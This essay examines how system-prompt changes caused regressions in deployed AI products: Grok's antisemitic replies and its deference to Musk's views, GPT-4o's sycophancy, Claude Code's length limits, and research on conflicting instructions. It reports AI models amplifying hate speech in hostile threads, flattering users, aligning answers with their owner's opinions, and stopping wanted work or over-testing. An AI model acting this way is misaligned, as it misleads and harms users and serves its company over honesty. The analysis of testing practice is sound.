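All three lines are reasonable for ordinary posts. But an instruction about tone or candour isn't limited to particular topics, so it applies to every post, including those meant to make the bot say something vile. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put being engaging above its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. Grok's replies also become part of the thread, so one bad reply could well have encouraged the next.

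xAI gives no failure rates for the lines, alone or together. Removing them one at a time can mislead, because if two lines each cause the fault, removing either one changes nothing. Testers also need to add each line on its own to a clean prompt. Outsiders who want to repeat the work need the exact text, and xAI's statement is careless about it. One of the three lines gains a word between the full list and the list of culprits, and the statement also quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that isn't in the full list.

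xAI says it tests Grok's specialised prompt before a release against the range of personas found on X, which should have included some hostile ones. The most likely explanation is that the tests never covered the eleven lines, because those lines arrived through a code change rather than a prompt edit. The tests need to use the complete text that reaches the model, and software can compare that text with the approved version whenever the code changes.

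### Whether the prompt was to blame

Training produced GPT-4o's flattery and the prompt edit only reduced it, so the case is weak evidence that prompt wording is dangerous. xAI said Grok's fault came from its instructions and was independent of the underlying model.

xAI's account has some support. It says no other service that used its models was affected, which suggests that the weights alone did not produce the replies. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* considers whether Grok's training data had become more hateful over time, but points out that this would not explain such a sudden change after a single update.

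The prompt may have triggered Grok's behavior without being the whole cause. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison added that if a prompt change could do so with Grok, xAI had been much looser about safety than its competitors. Giving the same eleven lines and the same threads to several companies' models would test Bicking's claim. The old GPT-4o prompt had a similar line about matching the user, apparently without comparable results, but ChatGPT's conversations are private and its users were not competing to provoke it in public.

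Willison had first suspected the instructions about media bias and political incorrectness in the published prompt, but the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that xAI also removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts. Without xAI's test results, outsiders can't tell how much that permission contributed to the posts.

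Outsiders could at least test the published prompts. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the prompts xAI had used at various times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on the government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

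### Speed of repair and speed of harm

OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt a day or two before it finished rolling back the model. That speed is a good reason to edit the prompt first when a misbehaving model has 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). But a bad instruction can reach users just as quickly. The GPT-4o update went through an A/B test and a two-day release, which gave OpenAI some chance to stop it early. The damage from the code change that altered Grok's instructions was public by the next morning, and xAI describes no gradual release for that change.

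In an emergency, a full set of tests may take too long. But a company can test the edited prompt on a few dozen stored messages, including hostile ones, in minutes, then try it on a small share of traffic before releasing it to everyone. Neither precaution would have delayed OpenAI's Sunday-night edit by much.

Deleting an instruction also doesn't remove what the model has already published. Grok's nickname became a meme, and within days it reappeared in Grok's answers even though the instruction was gone.

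### Grok 4 and the search for an opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it switched off the bot on X. The new model could search the web, and when users asked for its surname, it did so because it had none. Willison (2025) reprints xAI's explanation that the search turned up the meme and Grok gave the nickname as its answer.

Grok 4 also searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict between Israel and Palestine when asked for a one-word answer about which side it supported. The Decoder reports that it did the same for abortion and US immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango. When asked whom "one" should support in the conflict instead of whom "you" support, it gave a longer answer with a range of sources. The system prompt didn't mention Musk's opinions. xAI later explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions because it was an AI, so it looked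 for those of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company.

By 13 July xAI had added a note to the prompt that rejected this behaviour and included the words "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it announced further changes. One new line required Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The next sentence read: "If asked about such preferences, provide your own reasoned perspective." To address the surname problem, xAI also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own "identity, behavior, or preferences" and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction.

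These lines could easily be misapplied. If a user asks what Musk thinks about tariffs, the model should look up Musk's statements, but "such preferences" could be read as an instruction to give its own view instead. A journalist who asks what Grok posted on 8 July needs a web search, since the model's training data may not include those posts, but the instruction against searching covers Grok's behaviour and applies even when the user requests a search. xAI needed tests for both kinds of question, as well as for questions about surnames and the Middle East.

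### Testing after the incidents

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to allow behavioural problems to block a launch even when A/B results are good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 is good evidence that it began testing. The card reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with the replacement among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

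OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same grader produced the test scores, the model had in effect been trained for the test. The result from real conversations is more convincing because it covers messages that nobody chose for the test, although the grader could miss the same problems there. Neither result shows that OpenAI would stop a launch because of a bad score.

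OpenAI's later tests cover related harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance in October 2025. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated users in long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, and graded every reply instead of only the last. This matters because flattery can build up over many messages.

xAI said that it had replayed the posts and threads that triggered Grok's bad replies, and had added new monitoring and new checks before releases. The replay was a sensible regression test, but a weak check of the repair. Those threads had caused trouble with the eleven lines in place, so many would probably pass as soon as xAI deleted the lines. They would be more useful as permanent test cases for every later prompt.

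xAI had made similar promises before. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* describes an unauthorised prompt edit in May 2025, after which the company promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, the eleven unpublished lines reached the model.

Public evidence of xAI's testing came slowly. Grok 4 launched without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) reports a refusal test made up of single requests that break xAI's rules. This test would not reproduce the July failure, in which Grok took its tone from a whole thread. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, has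 sections on sycophancy and bias.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (October 2026), an outside comparison, rated Grok 4.20 moderate to high for sycophancy and GPT-5.4 roughly in the middle of the models tested. The scenarios were personal and work conflicts, so the ratings are more relevant to the kind of fault OpenAI had to fix than to Grok's behaviour in a hostile thread.

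## Claude Code in 2026: a harmful length limit and a much shorter prompt

OpenAI and xAI had no test for the faults they released in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic released a prompt instruction after weeks of testing, and withdrew it four days later because it had made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worse at programming. Claude Code works on a programmer's project through tool calls, which are the model's requests for the surrounding software to open a file, change a line or run a command. Between calls, the model can write a sentence or two about what it has found.

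### The length limits

Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic worked on the problem in training and in the way the product displays the model's thinking. It also added two length limits to the system prompt: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail."

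Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the limits with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since March. While investigating these complaints, Anthropic ran more line-by-line ablations on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

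Anthropic says the length limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not identify. Adding only the limits to an otherwise unchanged prompt would have shown whether they do harm by themselves. The same test applies to the lines xAI blamed for Grok's posts. Combined effects are plausible in coding-agent prompts, given that Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, labelled 21 patterns of interfering instructions in one company's prompt.

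The 3% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no sample size and does not say whether it means percentage points or a share of the earlier score. If the pass rate fell from 70% to 67%, and each prompt had its own set of tasks, the evaluation would need about 1,800 tasks per prompt for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Running both prompts on the same tasks would make that number much lower. On a small suite, a change this small means little. In Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a vendor's guide that uses synthetic data, average scores over 40 questions differed by up to 0.03 between identical runs. Anthropic also looked at several evaluations, which makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

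Both models' scores dropped, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The decision also didn't need strong evidence, because the limits saved few tokens. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* puts the saving from the same limits in Anthropic's internal version at about 1.2% of output tokens. The limits may have saved more with Opus 4.7, which had more to cut, but few programmers would accept worse code in exchange. The evidence was good enough to justify the reversal, but too weak to show that word limits harm coding in general.

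### Why the tests missed it

Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic's staff were using a different product. At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) describes a separate prompt for employees that already contained both limits. Unlike the public version, the employees' version also had a second agent that tried to break any substantial piece of work, and an instruction to run the tests and check the output before reporting success.

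Staff therefore probably used the limits with safeguards that caught some of the resulting mistakes, while the public had only the limits. This is an inference from the leaked code, and Anthropic may have changed the public version before 16 April. But it fits one of the company's remedies, having more employees use the exact public build.

Two unrelated faults also confused the diagnosis.

| Change | Dates in effect | Models affected |
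|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Both faults had ended before the length limits arrived, so the complaints of March and early April can't have been about the limits. But each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Complaints are much easier to sort when each one includes the model, settings and prompt version the user had.

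### How a word limit could affect code

Anthropic doesn't explain why the limits hurt coding. The most likely reason, though still a guess, is that they kept the model from writing useful notes, since what a model writes between tool calls affects what it writes later. Suppose the model finds that a date bug comes from a function used in three places, one of which relies on the wrong result. Recording this with the file names might take 40 words. Under the limit, the model might write only that it will fix the function, and ten tool calls later it could break the code that relies on the wrong result.

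The bug that deleted earlier reasoning offers some support. Anthropic says Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools. The comparison is imperfect because the length limit applied to the text between tool calls, so the model could still reason at length in its thinking, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation history.

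The model may also have misapplied the limit by shortening its reasoning, checks or code, which the instruction didn't mention. The wording may have made this more likely, because the 25-word limit, unlike the 100-word limit, had no exception for tasks that need more detail. Anthropic could test these explanations by removing each limit separately and measuring how much the model reasons and how often it runs tests.

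### New controls on prompt changes

Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, to continue the ablations, and to use new tools for reviewing and auditing prompt edits. It also added guidance for its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the model they target. It had written the length limits with Opus 4.7 in mind but also applied them to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

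Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will also get an even broader suite, a gradual release and a soak period (limited use before a wider release). The broader suite is probably the most important. The weeks of internal testing were in effect a soak period for the length limits, and more time doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong things. A gradual release would have reduced the number of people affected, but users might not have noticed a 3% drop.

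*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, describes the team's testing in mid-2026. Wu said the team starts with capability tests, in which Claude gets a complete task and the full codebase and has to fix the bugs. It then adds tests for behaviour that annoys people, such as stopping after two of a job's five parts to ask whether to continue, or telling the user it's time to go to sleep. The team ranks these complaints and writes tests for them one by one. A designated code owner must also approve every change to the system prompt. Even so, Wu said, the team isn't completely confident that a prompt edit is an improvement.

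### Deleting lines and running the tests

Authors can also use ablations to shorten a prompt. They remove a line, run the stored tests, and leave the line out if the results are no worse.

Deleting lines one at a time can go wrong when two lines prevent the same fault, because the tests still pass when either line is deleted and the fault returns only when both are gone. Small losses can also add up. If each of 30 deletions lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, no single comparison is likely to detect the loss, but the final prompt will score six points lower. The prompt's author therefore needs to compare the shortened prompt with the original as well as with the previous version.

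In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Shihipar writes that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) records that an earlier revision for Sonnet 4.5 shortened the prompt only from 188 lines to 169.

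An outside count broadly agrees with the 80% figure. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* captured the prompts and counted 2,686 words in the full version on Opus. The short version had 830 words with the memory feature on, a 69% cut, and 514 with it off, an 81% cut.

Shihipar's main reason is that the old prompt constrained the models too much. In transcripts of Anthropic's own use, the team found single requests in which the system prompt, the user and skills (instruction files that the agent loads for particular kinds of task) contradicted one another, for example about writing comments in code. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. The old prompt instructed Claude to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. These rules were wrong for some complex code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote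 incorrect comments. The new prompt instructs Claude to write code that matches the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom".

Anthropic also removed examples. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says the new models "want a smaller system prompt" and are more imaginative than the examples Anthropic gives them, so examples hold them back. This claim is stronger than the AI Alliance's finding that sample requests made almost no difference.

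The published result supports only part of this reasoning. The lack of a measurable loss suggests that the models didn't need the deleted lines for the tasks in the evaluations. To show that the lines made the models perform worse, Anthropic would have to report a gain from deleting them. In its advice for GPT-5.6, as Willison quotes it, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs, and cut total tokens by 41–66%. Those runs may not be typical of other companies' work.

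Coding evaluations are also a poor test of some of the deleted lines. A program passes its tests with or without comments, so if the new models still write too many comments, Anthropic is more likely to learn about it from behavioural tests or complaints.

Anthropic moved the instructions for code review and verification into skills, and the directions for using tools into the tools' own descriptions. This saves space in requests that don't need them, but the model can now fail to load the verification skill when it should. Tests of the shorter prompt should include tasks that call for each skill.

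The team reworded other lines. Wu told Willison that some instructions were right 90% of the time but always in the prompt. One told Claude to always verify changes to a product's interface, which is unnecessary when the user wants a quick text fix. The team revised it to ask Claude to run the app when making larger changes to the user's experience. Wu then pointed out that nobody had defined a large change, and that Claude should perhaps test small ones too. This was Askell's search for misapplied instructions, done on a prompt that had been in use for over a year.

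### Upsun's trial

Shihipar's post led the cloud company Upsun to try the same thing on its code-review agent. *Prompts are the new legacy code* reports that Upsun removed about 80% of the agent's system prompt and all four of its sub-agents. Each sub-agent was a separate run of the model that read the same code change with a different concern, such as security or correctness. Upsun replaced the four with a single reviewer instructed to search aggressively for defects. The main tests before and after the change both used Claude Opus 5.

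Upsun measured quality on 25 deliberately varied cases that it wrote by hand. It reports that quality did not change and that reviews came back about 25% faster. The cost of running all 25 cases fell from roughly $20 to $7.

This is a company's account of its own product, which is one reason for caution. Upsun also removed the prompt text and the sub-agents together, so the comparison can't show which change saved the money. Removing the sub-agents seems more likely to have done so, since each of them had to read the same files. The test set was also small. Even if the new version passed all 25 cases that the old one passed, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with new failures in 11% of reviews.

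The shorter prompt initially failed some cases that the old one had passed. Upsun removed five of them from the set, explaining that months of small fixes had fitted the old prompt to its tests and that it passed these five only because one phrase happened to match them. This explanation is believable, and it is useful that Upsun reported it. But removing cases because the new prompt fails them is risky, since it can make almost any new prompt look as good as the old one. The phrase might have helped the agent find a real type of defect. Testing both prompts on new cases with the same defects in different code would settle the question. If the old prompt passes those as well and the short one doesn't, the phrase was useful and the five cases belong in the set.

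A second Upsun agent, which looks for performance problems, gives a clearer reason to delete instructions. It found a problem but didn't report it because of a narrow rule that someone had added for an unrelated case. Upsun also found that models are bad at shortening prompts. When asked to make a section shorter and more general, they mostly added another special case to fix the failure at hand. Rehan's PromptSmith makes the smallest edit that should fix a group of failures, so it could lengthen a prompt in the same way if nobody asked it to delete anything.

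### Refitting a prompt to a new model

OpenAI has given similar advice. For GPT-5.5, it recommended starting with the smallest prompt that preserves what the product has to do, then adjusting it against representative examples. *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends that developers check the skills and project instruction files they give GPT-6 Astra. Astra follows instructions better than OpenAI's earlier models, so an unclear or conflicting line that had little effect before may make it stop work early.

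In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher of OpenAI explains how useful instructions become harmful. Earlier models needed encouragement to run tests, but Astra runs them anyway, so the same encouragement leads to unnecessary testing. Developers may also have written strong rules about asking first because their previous model acted without permission, and Astra may follow those rules and stop to ask even when the user would be happy for it to continue. Claude Code's comment and verification rules had similar problems.

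| Old instruction | Why developers wrote it | What it can do with a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Write no comments by default | Older models' comments were often incorrect | Leaves complex code unexplained |
| Always verify interface changes | Users want Claude to check its work | Adds needless checks to a small text edit |
| Run the tests | Older models needed encouragement | Leads to unnecessary testing |
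| Ask before acting | A previous model acted without permission | Stops work the user wanted done |

Although OpenAI advises writing less, its Astra guide also offers eleven sample instructions to add, including one to persist until the task is complete and one to avoid writing tests for minor changes. OpenAI tells developers to evaluate these instructions with their own model and workload. Provencher warns that guidance that helps the smaller models Sol and Luna may constrain Astra too much. Anthropic now has a different Claude Code prompt for each model, and older models still get the full text.

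A prompt's wording is therefore fitted to one model, and developers who switch models should expect to revise it. Breunig (2026) argues in *The Problem is Prompt Debt* that years of small fixes can tie an application to an old model, and cites a Berkeley-led study in which companies kept older models because newer ones broke their agents. Breunig also quotes Anthropic's warning in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that skills written for earlier models can "degrade output quality", and proposes defining the product's behaviour through measurements so that developers can evaluate a new model in hours instead of weeks.

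Tests last longer than wording, as Breunig says, but they can also become outdated. A developer whose old model did too little testing probably has cases that check whether the agent ran the tests. Astra could pass all of those cases while running an hour of tests for a spelling correction. The old cases are worth keeping, but the developer also has to read the new model's output and add cases for its new faults.

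### Lines with no recorded failure

Deleting a prompt line is risky without good tests for it, and many lines have none. The employees' version of Claude Code's prompt warned against deleting comments from code because they "may encode a constraint or a lesson from a past bug". The same is true of prompt lines, but the reasons for them are harder to recover than the reasons for code. For example, a comment in Claude Code's leaked source gives an incident number and explains that an unusual way of storing login tokens keeps them out of security software's logs. Authors have less reason to put such notes in a prompt, where the model would have to read them with every request. An outside archive by Piebald tracks the wording of Claude Code's prompts across 216 versions, which can help show when a line was added, but usually not which failure it was meant to fix.

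Suppose a forgotten line prevents a failure that would otherwise happen in one session out of 10,000. A suite of 500 ordinary cases has about a 5% chance of including such a session, so the tests will almost certainly pass without the line. If the product has a million sessions a day, deleting the line will cause about 100 failures a day. That may be acceptable if the failure is an unnecessary comment, but not if the agent deletes someone's files, which Shihipar gives as an example of what Anthropic's strong early instructions were meant to prevent.

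Keeping every unexplained line is also risky, as Upsun's performance agent shows. If the tests pass without a line about style, the author can probably delete it and restore it if users complain. Before deleting a line that might prevent serious harm, the author should try to find out what failure it was meant to fix by checking the edit history, asking whoever wrote it, and testing the prompt without it on messages designed to provoke failures.

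Software outside the prompt can sometimes provide the protection instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions against the conversation and can block them, so preventing a dangerous command doesn't depend entirely on the system prompt. For new lines, authors can avoid the problem by saving the message that produced the bad reply, the reply itself and the reason for the fix in a file the model doesn't read. Anyone who later wants to delete the line can start by running the saved message without it.

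## Experiments on how added instructions disturb other behaviour

Adding a line to a prompt can make a model worse at a task the line doesn't mention. Anthropic found this when two length limits made Claude Code worse at programming. Companies rarely publish enough detail to show how this happens, but researchers can study it on a small scale by adding one prompt component at a time and rerunning the same test cases.

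### Generic rules on three tasks

Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, tested whether general-purpose advice improves task-specific prompts, using two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a desktop computer. In the extraction task, the models turned text such as invoices into JSON. In the source task, they answered questions from supplied passages and cited them. The instruction task checked requirements such as the number of bullet points and whether the models refused when they should have. Each task had 30 cases, and a reply passed only if it passed every automatic check for its case.

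Commey compared five prompts. The baseline combines the task's own instructions with a minimal system prompt. The second adds a short wrapper about following instructions, the third adds generic rules to the end of the user's message, and the fourth uses a full "improved" system prompt. The fifth adds general guidance that explicitly preserves the task's rules about format and sources. An earlier version of the paper lists the generic rules: output only what the user requested, return JSON without Markdown code fences, cite sources in brackets, and refuse disallowed requests.

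| Cases passed, out of 30 | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Guidance preserving task rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Sources, Llama 3 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Sources, Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

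The generic rules caused the largest drop on Qwen's source questions, where passes fell from 26 to 9. With the same rules, Qwen passed 18 more extraction cases. Its total over all 90 cases went from 50 to 48, so an author who looked only at the overall pass rate would have seen almost no change.

Most of the other losses are too small to mean much. Llama 3 lost three source questions under the full system prompt. Even if no other results changed, with equally good prompts all three changes would go in the same direction 25% of the time. Commey also generated some of the 30 cases from templates, so they are less informative than 30 independently written ones.

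The extraction results show how much the scoring matters. In the earlier version of the experiment, Llama 3 passed all 20 extraction cases with the baseline and 90% with the generic rules, so the rules looked harmful. In the later version, which includes the original hand-written cases, it passed none with the baseline and 28 of 30 with the full system prompt. The results most likely differ because the first checker could extract JSON from surrounding text, while the second required the whole reply to be JSON. Which checker is right depends on whether the program that receives the reply can strip out extra text, and a prompt author has to settle that before deciding which prompt is better.

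Commey's explanation for why answers to source questions got worse is less convincing. In the earlier version, Commey blames pressure to be helpful and comprehensive, which supposedly led the models to add unsupported claims. But the listed rules call for less text, and replies to source questions took about 30% less time with the improved prompt, which Commey attributes to shorter answers. The later version describes missing citations, missing expected terms, and failures to say that the sources had no answer. Perhaps the rule to output only what was requested made Qwen drop its citations, even though another rule called for them. Adding the rules one at a time would test this.

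Commey also proposes a minimum evaluation suite. Every application should have a fixed set of cases, automatic checks, records of the prompt and model versions, and a sample of replies graded by people. An application that searches documents also needs records of what the search returned, and questions that the documents can't answer. An agent needs logs of its tool calls and tests in a sandbox, where its actions can do no harm. Each part must be meant to catch a particular failure.

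The data support having separate tests for each task, since two large changes did not show up in Qwen's overall score. The experiment provides little evidence about the rest of the suite, because it involved no agents or document search and did not compare the suite with a smaller one. Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per prompt to detect a difference of five percentage points. That is about right for pass rates around 90%, but near 50% an author would need nearly 1,600, unless they compare the prompts case by case.

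### Requirements the prompt leaves out

A prompt edit can also disturb behaviour that the prompt's author expects but never wrote down. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One requirement for the travel assistant was to warn users about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of these requirements, and the researchers used scripts and model judges to check the replies against all 20. The model judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

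In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement in more than 98% of replies even though the prompt did not state it. This share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as beginning with a summary, but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as the weather warning. A developer who wants conditional behaviour therefore usually has to ask for it in the prompt.

Compliance with a requirement also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompt didn't state it. After the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9 percentage points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. Adding a line about visas may therefore change how often the assistant mentions the weather, and tests of visa questions won't show that change.

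Changing the model has a similar effect. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. The number of regressions depends on the threshold for counting one, and *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) lists the definition of a regression in variable output as an open problem. The threshold should depend on how much harm the regression would do. A 5% drop probably matters for warnings about dangerous activities but may not for skimmable replies.

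Stating every requirement in a prompt causes failures of its own. When a prompt had one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. If failures were independent and GPT-4o met each requirement 85% of the time, it would meet all 19 in about 5% of replies.

Yang and colleagues suggest stating only the requirements that need to be stated. They used a search program to choose which ones to include, and the resulting prompts scored 3.8% higher on average with over 40% fewer tokens. The program scored replies on every requirement, including those it had left out of the prompt. This guards against the losses that Han and Kim found with other optimizers, which those optimizers did not score.

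### How many instructions a model can follow

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models can follow far more instructions of some kinds. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. The testing company Arize ran a harder version in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began missing words at about 750.

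Including a given word is an unusually easy instruction to follow, because the word can go almost anywhere and the model doesn't have to keep track of it afterwards. It is much harder to write exactly nine sentences, or to make each sentence longer than the last. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on combinations of 36 kinds of constraint, from required words to sentence counts. GPT-5.5 did best, but when given seven constraints, it satisfied all seven in fewer than half its replies. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

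The two results also use different measures. One is the share of instructions followed, and the other is whether all of them were followed. A report with 99% of 5,000 required words scores well on the first but fails the second, because 50 words are missing. System prompts need both measures. A reply that omits a stock phrase may be acceptable if it gets everything else right, but a reply that breaks a rule about personal data fails even if it obeys the other 19 rules.

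If a model follows each of k instructions with probability r, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability r^k. At 95% each, a model follows all of 10 instructions in 60% of replies, and all of 40 in 13%. Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, but the formula doesn't work with averages over different models. With eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41% of the time on average, so the formula would predict that they satisfy all eight in less than 0.1% of replies. The actual figure was 5.7%, probably because the average mixed strong models with weak ones. To use the formula, a prompt's author needs the rates for the model the product uses.

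Models also follow individual instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. In Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five rules covered features such as length and paragraph count, and the rest required or forbade particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of replies with ten rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If failures were independent, the model followed each of the ten rules about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have obeyed all 40 rules in 77% of replies, but it did so in only 24%.

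Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, this raised average compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. Commey found that Qwen did worse with rules in the user's message than with the full system prompt, but given Eliav's results, this is not a reason to prefer system prompts in general.

In Vasileva's tests, asking models to plan before writing did not raise the number of constraints they could handle. Letting them correct a reply, or taking the best of five replies, raised it by only one or two.

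These benchmarks exaggerate how many instructions a model has to follow at once, because every instruction in them applies to every reply. A support assistant with an 80-line system prompt may need only six of those lines to answer a refund question. But it also has to work out which six apply, and the benchmarks don't test that. None of the 2026 tests included GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so the strongest current models may do better.

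### Four ways a new line causes damage

An author can't tell from a drop in the pass rate how to repair the prompt. Shortening the prompt may help if it has too many instructions, but won't help if two of the remaining lines contradict each other.

Direct conflict between instructions is the easiest cause to recognise. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, one of which required JSON. It produced valid JSON but broke four of the others. One of these required a Markdown heading and another a closing summary line, neither of which can appear outside the JSON object. The model also broke an instruction to use lowercase text, which looks avoidable because JSON doesn't need capitals.

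Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions and found 15 pairs that were logically impossible to satisfy together. They report that about 12% of the other pairs failed together significantly more often than their separate failure rates would predict, although their 95% interval runs only from 4.6% to 11.6%. One of these pairs asked for exactly five bullets and a section on assumptions. The model never satisfied both, perhaps because it also put the assumptions in bullets.

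Vasileva, who found that failures are nearly independent, removed incompatible combinations before testing. Anand and Chattaraj left them in because real prompts contain them, which may be why their result seems to contradict Vasileva's. A random set of 20 of their 22 instructions has about 12 impossible pairs, so part of the decline they measured was logically unavoidable for any model. They also had Claude rewrite the instructions as an organised checklist with rules for which one takes priority in a conflict. This raised compliance by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini but made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

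A model can also neglect an instruction because it has so many to follow. When Yang and colleagues stated 19 requirements together, GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81%, although the researchers saw no obvious conflict. Extra text alone may cause some of this neglect. When Anand and Chattaraj padded a 20-instruction prompt without adding instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 63% to 49%, though the other two models improved slightly.

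A model can also apply an instruction too widely, as when one applied Anthropic's rule against bullet points to directions for installing a printer. *Automated Prompt Testing*, a post in a personal newsletter, checked for this with a prompt of about 800 words meant for questions with hidden moral dimensions or far-reaching consequences. It also tested the prompt on questions about bike repair and chicken tikka masala, where the prompt should have had no effect.

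A line that gives the model a persona can change its replies on every subject. A 2026 study of expert personas found gains in tone and format but losses in factual accuracy. A health app that tells its model to be a senior physician might therefore get better-organised replies with more mistakes about doses, and tests that checked only tone and layout would miss those mistakes.

Different experiments can separate these causes.

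| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct conflict | Test the new line and the disturbed instruction without the rest of the prompt | The model can follow each alone but not both |
| Competition for attention | Replace the new line with an unrelated instruction of similar length | The damage remains |
| Instruction applied too widely | State when the new line applies | The damage disappears where the line doesn't apply |
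| Changed persona | Replace the role with direct requests for the same tone and format | Factual accuracy recovers |

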